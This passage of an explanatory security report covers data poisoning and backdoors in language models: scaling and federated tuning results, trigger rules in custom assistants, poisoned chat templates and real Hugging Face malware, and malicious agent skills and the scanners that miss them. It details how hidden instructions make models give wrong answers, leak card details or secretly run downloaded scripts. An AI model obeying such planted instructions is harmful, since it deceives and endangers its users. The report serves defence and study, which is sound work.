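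The tuning experiments also leave out poison without a trigger. The three behaviours they cover (complying with harmful requests, switching language and leaking credentials) all depend on one. They don't cover adverts in review summaries, slanted answers about a politician, clean-label examples or subliminal learning. When an attack targets a whole task, the share of poison among that task's examples probably matters a good deal, but *PoisonForge* could not test this because it had no clean examples of its target tasks.

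*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests an attack where a teacher model writes the poisoned responses, and reports that diluting them with clean data can weaken the attack. However, the defender needs enough clean data they can trust, and someone who had that might not need the stranger's dataset. Dilution can also backfire, since Clarke and colleagues found that closely matched clean examples strengthened a backdoor, though their attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With the outdated bird names, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the planted behaviour in Gemma 3 from 77.3% to 7.7%.

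There is fairly strong evidence that a bigger clean dataset gives little protection against a backdoor with an unusual trigger. An owner should ask how many examples a single stranger could have contributed, which can't be determined from a figure such as "less than 0.1%" alone.

### Larger and smaller models

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found that they were, at least for the attack that made models judge any mention of James Bond favourably. With 100 wrongly labelled examples, the model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million. The model with 11 billion made no more of these errors than the 3-billion one, which was already wrong nearly every time. The pattern reversed for the attack that ruined output on any task, which lowered scores by 36.9 points in the smallest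 model and 25.0 in the largest.

Three model sizes from one family are limited evidence. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tuned 24 models from eight families on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned more from the poisoned examples on two of three objectives. On the third, a backdoor that adds a security flaw to code in a chosen year, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

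| Study | What the poison teaches | Model sizes (weights) | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | To judge any text with the trigger favourably | 0.77 to 11 billion | Larger models more vulnerable |
| Wan and colleagues | To fail at any task when the trigger is present | 0.77 to 11 billion | Largest model less vulnerable |
| Bowen and colleagues | To answer harmful requests | 1.5 to 72 billion | Larger models more vulnerable |
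| Bowen and colleagues | To criticise Joe Biden | 1.5 to 72 billion | Larger models more vulnerable |
| Bowen and colleagues | To write flawed code in a chosen year | 1.5 to 72 billion | Unclear |
| Sun and colleagues | To insert certain words in one task | 2 to 32 billion | No consistent relation |

Training length doesn't explain why Bowen and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues, since both teams trained adapters and made a similar number of passes through the data (five and six). Training length could matter in other comparisons, because Wan and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes to reach the same error rate. A short training run would therefore exaggerate the difference between model sizes, and a long one could hide it.

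The objectives differ more. To judge every kind of text favourably, a model must apply what it learned to new tasks, which larger models tend to do better. Putting "Guatemala" into a poem doesn't require this, and in *PoisonForge* the design of the poison affected success far more than the choice of model did.

The two studies probably also disagree partly because they compared models differently. Bowen and colleagues compared large and small models within each family. Sun and colleagues sorted their 12 models into three size groups, so differences between families could hide an effect of size. Their results for poems hint at such an effect. In the Qwen 2 family, mean success was 30.1% at 3 billion weights, 37.1% at 7 billion, 52.2% at 14 billion and 47.6% at 32 billion. Qwen 3 rose from 33.7% at 4 billion to 46.5% at 8 billion. Llama rose by about two points, and Gemma 2, which was also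 the exception in Bowen and colleagues' study, fell by nearly three. Gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, and only the two largest Qwen 2 models were above 10 billion. Still, the two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The pretraining results don't show whether larger models are easier to poison, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, that could have offset a slight dilution effect from the extra clean text. Larger models are probably somewhat easier to poison for some objectives, but the effect is too uneven to justify choosing a small model as a defence.

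### Poison spread across many participants

In federated tuning, there is no single dataset to inspect. Several organisations, such as hospitals, improve a shared model without showing each other their data. Each tunes a copy on its own examples and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. Researchers have mostly worried about participants who send bad changes on purpose. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied what happens when every participant is honest but some have downloaded the same poisoned material.

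In their account, the change from an affected participant is roughly

Δ = (1 − λ) × (task part) + λ × (backdoor part) + noise

where λ is the weight of the poisoned examples. Random noise tends to cancel when the server averages the changes. The backdoor parts all push the model in nearly the same direction, so they add up, even if each is too small to stand out.

The experiments used ten participants, two models with about 7 billion weights each, and two sets of factual questions. When 2% of every participant's data was poisoned, the attack success rate was above 70%, and it levelled off near 95% from 6% poison. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. The experiments changed the share of poisoned examples but not the size of the dataset, so they can't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share.

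The attack's success depended heavily on how many participants held poisoned data. At a poison ratio of 10%, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten was affected, but more than 60% of the time when four were. Two existing defences, which discard changes that look unlike the rest, kept success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants were affected. The paper's description of current defences as fundamentally ineffective is therefore too strong. Both defences did fail once most participants were affected, because the poisoned changes were then the normal ones. This could happen without any wrongdoing by the participants if most of them used the same poisoned public dataset.

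## Hidden instructions in custom assistants and chat templates

An attacker who can add text to a model's input every time it runs may need only one sentence to change the model's behaviour. The builder of a custom assistant can put this sentence in the assistant's instructions, and someone who republishes a model can put it in the chat template. It works immediately and leaves the weights as their developer released them. By contrast, someone who poisons a dataset has to plant enough examples and then hope that a stranger's training run teaches the model the intended behaviour.

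### How a custom assistant is put together

Each time a user sends a custom assistant a message, the platform joins the builder's text and the user's message into one long input, and the model responds to all of it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a malicious assistant's input had four parts:

input = task instruction + attacker's instruction + sample answers + user's text

The task instruction might be to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The sample answers, usually four, show the model what its output should look like. A benign assistant has all the same parts except the attacker's instruction. The user writes only the last part of the prompt and normally sees only the response.

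Builders can keep an assistant's instructions secret to protect their work, but this secrecy hides malicious instructions equally well, even from a company that connects the assistant to its own software.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and encouraging people to use plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Koumpouras (2026) gives the retirement date as 11 December 2026 in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*. The experiments on custom GPTs remain relevant because plugins and Google's Gems, which are similar to custom GPTs, also contain instructions that somebody else may have written.

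### Rules with a hidden condition

Zhang and colleagues carried out the first study of backdoors in such instructions. The attacker writes a rule telling the model to give a particular answer whenever the user's text meets a condition. They tried three kinds of condition:

- **Word:** the text contains a chosen word.
- **Syntax:** the text has a certain grammatical form, such as opening with a subordinate clause.
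- **Topic:** the text is about a chosen subject, such as sport.

A condition based on the text's topic is the hardest to notice because nobody has to insert anything into the text. It is also harder for the model to follow, since the model must identify the topic before applying the rule. The team therefore told the model to name the topic first and then judge the sentiment, and removed any sample answers that contradicted the rule.

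They tested six models, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3, on five datasets of film reviews, text messages, news stories, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 when the attacker wanted the answer "negative". Guessing would give an attack success rate of 50% in every row.

| Condition | Texts | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Attack success rate |
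|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Film reviews | 96.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| A sentence form | Film reviews | 96.0% | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Topic: sport | News stories | 98.3% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic: legitimate messages | Text messages | 94.0% | 86.5% | 58.5% |

The word rule worked every time and did not reduce accuracy. The sentence-form rule reduced accuracy by 6.5 points, possibly because some honest reviews also begin that way. The rule for legitimate text messages did barely better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling legitimate messages from spam, since a model can't apply a rule if it doesn't recognise the condition.

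Weaker models followed the rules less reliably. On the encyclopedia entries, which have 14 possible answers, the sentence-form rule succeeded 38.1% to 59.0% of the time with Llama 2, compared with 85.1% to 91.9% with GPT-4. The gap also appeared when the team told models to refuse to summarise any conversation containing a certain word. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 refused every time, while the three smaller models refused in 27.5% to 62.5% of cases. Choosing a better model therefore doesn't protect against these attacks, because its ability to follow instructions extends to malicious ones.

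Sample answers were a poor way to plant the behaviour. When the attacker poisoned two of the four samples and left out the written rule, the success rate on film reviews was between 39.5% and 53.0%, about what guessing would give. Adding poisoned samples to a written rule weakened the rule's effect in four of the six models. With two poisoned samples out of eight, GPT-3.5's attack success rate on product reviews fell from 99.2% to 47.8%.

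Most of these assistants were built for the experiment, but one was a general writing assistant from the GPT Store, with instructions its builder had made public. The team added a rule to a private copy, which then refused to summarise 85% of the conversations containing the trigger. Its other summaries were about as good as before, scoring 0.372 instead of 0.374 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries.

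### Checking written instructions

Platforms can read the instructions hidden from users, so they are the obvious place to check them. Reviewing 3 million assistants by hand is not feasible, but another language model can do it. Zhang and colleagues collected 198 real sets of instructions from the GPT Store, planted a word rule in each, and asked four models to tell the poisoned versions from the originals.

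The model checked for malicious intent in two ways. In one, it judged the purpose of the whole text. In the other, called sentence-level intent analysis, it checked whether any single sentence was meant to manipulate the output under some condition. The table gives the miss rate (the share of malicious items a detector fails to flag) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

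| Checking model | Whole text: miss rate | Whole text: false positive rate | Each sentence: miss rate | Each sentence: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 35.9% | 47.0% | 30.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral | 47.5% | 21.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0% | 25.3% | 0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 0% | 7.7% |

Checking each sentence was better on both measures for all four models. The planted rule is one sentence in an otherwise legitimate text, so it is easy to miss when judging the text's overall purpose. The false alarms are harder to get rid of because legitimate instructions also contain many conditions. For example, a shop's assistant might have one for customers who ask about refunds.

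With a false positive rate of 5.8%, the GPT-3.5 check would raise about 174,000 false alarms across 3 million assistants. If, for illustration, one assistant in 1,000 were malicious, the check would flag all 3,000 of them, but they would make up less than 2% of the flagged assistants, and someone would have to sort through the false alarms.

Newer models detect malicious instructions better. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label instructions as backdoored or clean. It caught every explicit rule of the three kinds that Zhang and colleagues had used, and it never flagged a clean instruction. It missed 20% of the attacks that worked through the model's reasoning steps, where the malicious part looks like one more step in solving a problem. It missed 60% to 100% of the instructions that a program had refined.

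The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the clean instructions made for an easier test than real ones from the GPT Store, which are longer and messier. They were counterparts of the malicious instructions, written for simple tasks such as judging sentiment or doing arithmetic. The 20% figure is also rough, since the team ran each check only five times.

Chen and colleagues also tried a check that needs no access to the instructions. They published the malicious instructions as custom GPTs and asked each assistant whether it showed signs of a backdoor. This check detected every explicit rule but missed 40% of attacks in reasoning steps. A user can run it in a minute, but an assistant's denial is weak evidence that it is safe.

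### What the user of an assistant can do

The other defence Zhang and colleagues proposed is a neutralising instruction. Before each text, the user, or the company whose software calls the assistant, adds a sentence telling the model to ignore the special instruction and do only the stated task. Accuracy mostly held steady, but the protection was inconsistent. With a word rule on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

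The paper reports a larger effect for topic rules, where the average fell from 98.0% to 61.7% across the five models other than GPT-4. However, the 98.0% starting figure doesn't match the paper's main results, where the rule with the same dataset, topic and target answer averaged about 63% on those models. If 63% is the right starting point, the neutralising instruction had almost no effect.

The test also gave the defender an advantage, because the attacker's rule was labelled "Special Instruction" and the neutralising sentence referred to it by that name. A real attacker has no reason to label the rule, and the user can't look up what to call it.

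Users can also inspect their own texts for triggers. A tool that looks for words that don't fit their surroundings was tested on texts containing the trigger word. It flagged 79% of the film reviews and at least 96% of the news stories, encyclopedia entries and product reviews, but only 25% of the text messages. It flagged between 10% and 22% of texts with a trigger sentence form, since every word in them is normal. It can't help with a topic rule, because the user's text contains nothing unusual.

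### What a chat template does

People who run a model on their own computer depend on the chat template that comes with it rather than on a platform's hidden instructions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template is necessary because chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, while a chat model, like its base model, continues a piece of text. Each message has one of three roles: user, assistant, or system. System messages contain standing directions on how the model should behave.

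The template joins these messages into a single text, marks the role of each, and usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next message. Without that final marker, the model might continue the user's question instead of answering it. The markers differ even between models tuned from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform much worse. A model's author therefore has to supply a template, and most users have no reason to look at it.

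Suppose someone asks a model which kettle to buy. A normal template only adds the markers to the question, but a poisoned one could also add a system message telling the model to recommend one brand. The chat window shows the stored list of messages, which the template doesn't change. The added message is only in the text that the software prepares for the model, so the user sees just their own question and an ordinary-looking recommendation.

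Like the rule in a custom assistant, the addition can depend on a trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, write this as follows, where *m* is the conversation, T(*m*) is the text from the honest template, and *p* is the attacker's instruction:

T′(*m*) = *p* followed by T(*m*), if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(*m*) = T(*m*), otherwise

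This closely resembles the virtual prompt that Yan and colleagues trained into a model's weights, except that here *p* is part of the model's input, so a log of the complete input would reveal it.

If the trigger is absent, a backdoored chat template gives the model exactly the text that a clean template would have produced, so the model's responses can't reveal the backdoor. A backdoor in the weights may occasionally affect responses even without the trigger. However, a template is short enough for a person to read.

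In 2024 the researcher Patrick Peng showed that a malicious chat template could run code on the computer that loaded the model, and developers responded by restricting what templates can do. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, published in July 2025, showed that a template can do harm within those restrictions, because templates normally add text to the model's input. Pillar also pointed out that a repository can display a clean template while the model file contains a different one.

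### Measurements on eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu measured how well poisoned chat templates work on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean template and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger. The triggers were polite phrases that people might add to a question.

In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to give wrong but plausible answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both the poisoned template and the trigger were present, but changed by less than two points on average when only one was. Under the attack, the largest Llama model answered 0.2% of the questions correctly, while the Qwen models scored highest, at 25.3%. The wrong answers were believable. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had wanted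 for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

In another test, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web link. The success rate averaged about 90% for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in the response's formatting, and 67% for an encoded one. No model produced the link in any of the other conditions.

The team repeated the tests on four inference engines (the programs that load and run a model), and the results differed by less than 5% on average. They used only three of the 18 models for this comparison, but there is little reason to expect the others to behave differently, because all four engines run the template before the model receives any input. The same month, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) described a similar attack in *BadTemplate*. Three of them had also worked on the 2024 study of custom assistants.

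Success rates varied more with agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the hidden instruction took control of the agent's actions in 60.9% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 68.9% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and 19.2% with Qwen3. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task or reached its length limit before producing an action, so the low rate doesn't mean that Qwen3 recognised the attack.

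The benchmarks' own defences made little difference. They are meant to stop an agent from obeying instructions in web pages, emails and tool descriptions, but text from the template arrives as a system message, which has the highest authority. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the success rate with the Mistral model from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on an unmodified online shopping agent. When the agent reached a mock shop's checkout page, it sent the customer's card details to a test server and then completed the purchase as normal. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. The sample is very small, but the results agree with those of the larger tests.

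Fogel and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, found that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit. Fogel's team describes the link only as a correlation.

### Reading the templates

Since a template is readable, the simplest check is to compare it with the one the original developer published. An added rule shows up as extra lines. But many people also change templates for legitimate reasons, such as fixing the format or adding a company's own directions, and the comparison flags those changes too.

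A more selective scanner could flag templates that search the user's message for particular words and, if they find them, add a system message containing orders, as backdoored templates typically do. Fogel and colleagues say that such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned models they examined, but they expect that a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern. Users can also avoid the problem by setting their software to use a template they have reviewed instead of the one in the file.

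Reading the templates by hand is realistic because most models share them. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs a model and its template into one file for use on ordinary computers. These files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 260 hours.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson extracted the templates and related instructions from about 156,000 GGUF models that were on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates and noise, he had roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, and none of them was malicious. He concluded that the attack was plausible and that nobody was using it yet, but somebody had started to by the end of November.

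### The Mir2k and timdedid models

Of the five malicious models in Düzgün's November scan of Hugging Face, two came from the account Mir2k and three from timdedid. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates and that the two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads.

All five models were advertised as uncensored, meaning that somebody had removed their tendency to refuse requests. Such models suit attackers because they are popular, seldom come from the original developer, and are so numerous that a malicious one can go unnoticed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of them in July. Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, presumably to have them ready for the releases.

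The two Mir2k files contained a hidden Windows program for spying on the computer's owner. The program was stored after the end of the model's data, in a part of the file that software for running the model never reads, so the model worked normally and loading it did no harm. The altered template contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract and run the program.

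The timdedid models targeted agents. If the user's message contained a certain very common pair of words, the template added a fake system directive instructing any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. The attack could work only if the model obeyed the directive and the agent had permission to run the command. The three files were identical copies of a small 1.7-billion-parameter model, and small models often follow instructions poorly.

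The number of victims is unknown. The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) makes the same point. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of the timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads.

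### Templates that change after a scan

Mir2k uploaded its two models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates with malicious ones on 26 November. Approval of a model therefore applies only to the version reviewed. A company that automatically downloads the latest version could have approved a model on 25 November, when its template was still harmless, and received the malicious template a day later.

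The hidden program was in the files from the start, but the template used to get people to run it was added later. A scan for data after the end of the model would therefore have caught the files on the first day, while a scan of the templates alone would not have. People who downloaded the files early have the program without the template, and disabling the repository does not remove those copies.

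Hugging Face's antivirus scanner checks a repository's files each time somebody commits a change, according to the company's *Malware Scanning*. But repeated scans help only if the scanner looks for the right kind of threat. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor scanners for pickle files raised an alert on the live Mir2k files. The poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test also passed Hugging Face's checks. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models, about the problem, but neither had committed to a fix before the research was published.

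Users can protect themselves by keeping to a version that has been checked. KIberblick recommends recording the checked file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and distributing exactly that file within a company. If the file changes, its hash changes too, and the new version needs its own check. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one somebody checked, so the file may still contain problems that the check missed.

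Users of a custom assistant don't have this option because they have no file to keep or hash to compare. If a builder edits the instructions after a review, users can't see any sign of the change.

Düzgün's scan also covered public repositories only as they were on one day, 26 November, which happened to be the day Mir2k changed its templates. Its count of five therefore excludes any templates that attackers had already withdrawn or had not yet made malicious. Timing may also explain why Hodgkinson found nothing in January, since the Mir2k repositories did not exist until November.

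## Malicious skills for AI agents and the scanners that check them

A malicious skill can do more damage than a malicious custom assistant because an agent acts on the skill's instructions and may run its scripts.

### What a skill contains

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support the format. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions. It opens other files or runs scripts only if the instructions call for them.

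The agent usually runs a skill's script without reading the code and receives only the output, so the script can return the right answer while doing something else in the background. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker control of the user's computer. A skill's instructions can also do harm without any script, because the agent follows them using the access it already has, and the skill format doesn't mark them as coming from a stranger.

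Users typically approve a skill once, when they install it. Li and colleagues point out that this approval covers all of the skill's instructions in every later session, even if the author has since changed them. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the standard doesn't require software to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code takes the list into account, but the company's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Some products let users limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

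### The ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. Its users connect it to their email, calendars and messages, and get skills for it from ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more.

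The security firm Koi made the campaign public the next day. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube summarisers, stock trackers and automatic updaters, and some were named with misspellings of "ClawHub".

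The documentation for most malicious skills described a plausible tool, often at great length, and said that the user first had to install another program, which was malware. The Mac version of this malware stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. The skill's folder contained directions for getting the malware, but not the malware itself, and either the user or the agent might follow them. Three of the six skills outside the main campaign instead carried the attack in their own code. Two were working tools for a prediction market, with a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the user's computer. The third was a weather tool that sent the attacker a settings file containing the user's keys to paid AI services.

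Reports of the campaign give very different totals. Besides Koi and Antiy, the security company Snyk counted malicious skills on ClawHub that month and reported its count in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in February 2026 | Source | Malicious | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Koi | 341 | Skills listed on the hub, out of 2,857 |
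| 3 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand, out of 3,984 |
| 5 | Antiy | 1,184 | Packages the hub had ever held |
| 16 | Koi | 824 | Skills found as the hub grew past 10,700 |

Koi's count rose from 341 to 824 because the hub nearly quadrupled in size and attackers kept publishing, though the malicious share fell from 12% to about 8%. Antiy's count of 1,184, the largest, came out before Koi's update. It is higher because Antiy searched the hub's historical repository, which included packages ClawHub had already taken down. Twelve accounts published all 1,184 packages, and one of them published 677. Snyk's count is low partly because its team didn't have time to review every skill its tools flagged.

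ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills and began hiding any skill that three users had reported. Antiy called these measures necessary but far from sufficient. When it published its report, 60 packages from one of the twelve accounts were still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads.

### How common malicious skills are

ClawHub in early February was an extreme case. In January, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other sites, skills.rest and SkillsMP, neither of which scans the skills it lists. A search for suspicious code and wording narrowed these to 4,287. The team ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and saw worrying behavior in 762 cases, such as a skill sending the fake keys to an outside address. Two researchers examined these by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 627 of the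 skills collected.

Of the 157 malicious skills, 54.1% came from one attacker who imitated well-known brands. The team found 632 separate problems across the 157 skills, with 84.2% in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in program files.

Yang and colleagues later reviewed the same 157 skills and classed only 95 as malicious, with 34 benign and 28 risky or suspicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if its author meant to compromise the user, and some skills were merely careless or too ambiguous to judge. Liu and colleagues had also looked for deliberate abuse, and they cite the sites' removal of all 157 as independent support for their finding. However, a site might well remove a doubtful skill as a precaution.

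The true number could also be higher than 157. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks, which suggests they missed about 80 in total. Another 93.2% of those rechecked contained triggers that had not activated within the minute allowed, and it is unclear how many were malicious. The survey suggests that roughly one or two skills per thousand were malicious on two sites in one month.

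Many malicious skills are copies, so collections of them are less varied than their size suggests. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes 703 malicious skills gathered from public sites, but 86.3% used the same trick of requiring a fake extra program, and two accounts had published 81%. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates with identical files, leaving 193 skills, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious.

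A scanner that recognises one campaign will appear to work well on a collection made up mostly of that campaign's skills. When Guo and colleagues scored tools only on skills collected from public sites, VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus programs, moved from near the bottom of their ranking to the top. The share of malicious skills it caught changed by 66 percentage points.

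### How the scanners decide

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including every one used by a public hub whose code and blocking rules were available. They fall into three types:

- **Rule-based scanners** search the files for known patterns, such as code that reads passwords or phrases that tell an agent to ignore its instructions. Each match has a severity, and the scanner blocks a skill if the matches are serious enough. ClawHub's own scanner and the community tool skillscan-security work this way.
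- **Mixed scanners** add a language model. In Cisco's skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove anything the rules found. In NVIDIA's skillspector, a second round of review by the model can discard findings from either source.
- **Agent-based scanners** give an agent tools for reading and searching the files and ask it to judge whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gathers information, looks for problems and then reviews its own findings. The community tool skill-vetter is itself a skill that takes a coding agent through a checklist.

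Rules are fast and cost almost nothing to run, but they detect only what someone has written a rule for. A language model can interpret an instruction in unfamiliar wording, but its verdict can vary between runs. Across three runs of each scanner with the same model, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills from Liu and colleagues' survey, and skill-vetter on 33.3%.

### Results on seven datasets

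The test set contained 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Two datasets came from public sites, and researchers built the other five. The team tried three language models, and the table shows each scanner with the model that gave its best overall score.

| Scanner | Method | Used by a hub | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | Yes | 92.6% | 0% |
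| skillscan-security | Rules | No | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules alone | Yes | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | Rules alone | Yes | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | No | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The best scanner overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones, but no hub uses it. The best scanner that a hub uses, skill-scanner, missed fewer malicious skills but flagged nearly three times as many benign ones.

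A more expensive model did not reliably help. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 lowered its miss rate only to 5.4% and raised its false positive rate to 30.8%. Cost isn't the main obstacle to scanning. Running skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent per skill, so checking all 4 million skill files on SkillsMP would cost under $5,000.

Skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues had its reports. Most of these warnings can't have been about malicious skills, unless such skills were far more common on ClawHub than any survey suggests. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 of the hub's skills from May, and ClawHub's automated review had judged only 206 (0.3%) malicious. The paper, whose authors work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, describes skillspector's findings as advice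 about risk that shouldn't block a skill by themselves, but a user who reads "do not install" is unlikely to see them that way.

The same study compared skillspector with VirusTotal and a set of fixed rules, and found that they rarely agreed. A single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, but skillspector flagged only 14. This is probably because skillspector concentrates on what the instructions allow an agent to do, while the evidence against these skills was mostly in program files. The language model that judged the 206 skills malicious had seen the scanners' results, so its verdicts are not an independent test of the scanners. Still, a hub that relied on one scanner would probably miss many malicious skills.

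### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Many legitimate skills need to do things that malicious ones also do. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% were about access to passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent a key to an outside service, but that service had issued the key and the skill was only logging in.

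Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, usually with no evidence that an attacker could reach it. Others came from mistaking untidiness for malice, for example when a skill's description did not list everything the skill did. Some were bad matches, such as when a rule flagged the word "ignore" in a harmless sentence. One skill told the agent not to ask for permission before starting the third phase of a task, and a scanner flagged this as an attempt to get around the user's control.

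### Why scanners miss malicious skills

Rule-based scanning mostly failed to recognise the attack. Either no rule covered the malicious code, or the harmful instruction was written in ordinary language, as in the ClawHavoc skills. Adding rules or raising their severity would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. For example, skillscan-security's rule on undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones.

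Scanners that use a language model had usually found the malicious part of the skills they failed to block. This was true of 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, and of 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models. The most common reason for not blocking a skill, in 92 cases, was that it contained harmful instructions but no code to carry them out. This is a poor reason, because an agent can carry out the instructions itself.

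In 20 other cases, skill-vetter treated manipulated answers as a quality problem. For instance, it detected that one skill told the agent to favour a particular vendor in its evaluations, but passed the skill because it classed the instruction as dishonest rather than as a security threat.

Yang and colleagues fixed some of these errors by adding a few paragraphs to skill-vetter's instructions, telling it not to dismiss an attack for these reasons and to check whether a sensitive action served the skill's purpose. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on 150 new benign skills from *MalSkillBench* fell from about 66 to 9, and misses among 150 malicious ones fell from about 11 to 6. The changes improved the overall score in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

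### When few skills are malicious

A false positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to a very large number of harmless skills. Let *b* be the share of skills that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is then

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

If skill-vetter scanned the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' survey, and 157 of them were malicious, it would catch about 146 and miss 11, given its miss rate of 7.0%. It would also flag 6.3% of the 98,223 harmless skills, or about 6,190, so only about 2% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. If only 95 of the skills in the survey were malicious, as Yang and colleagues judged, that share would be 1.4%.

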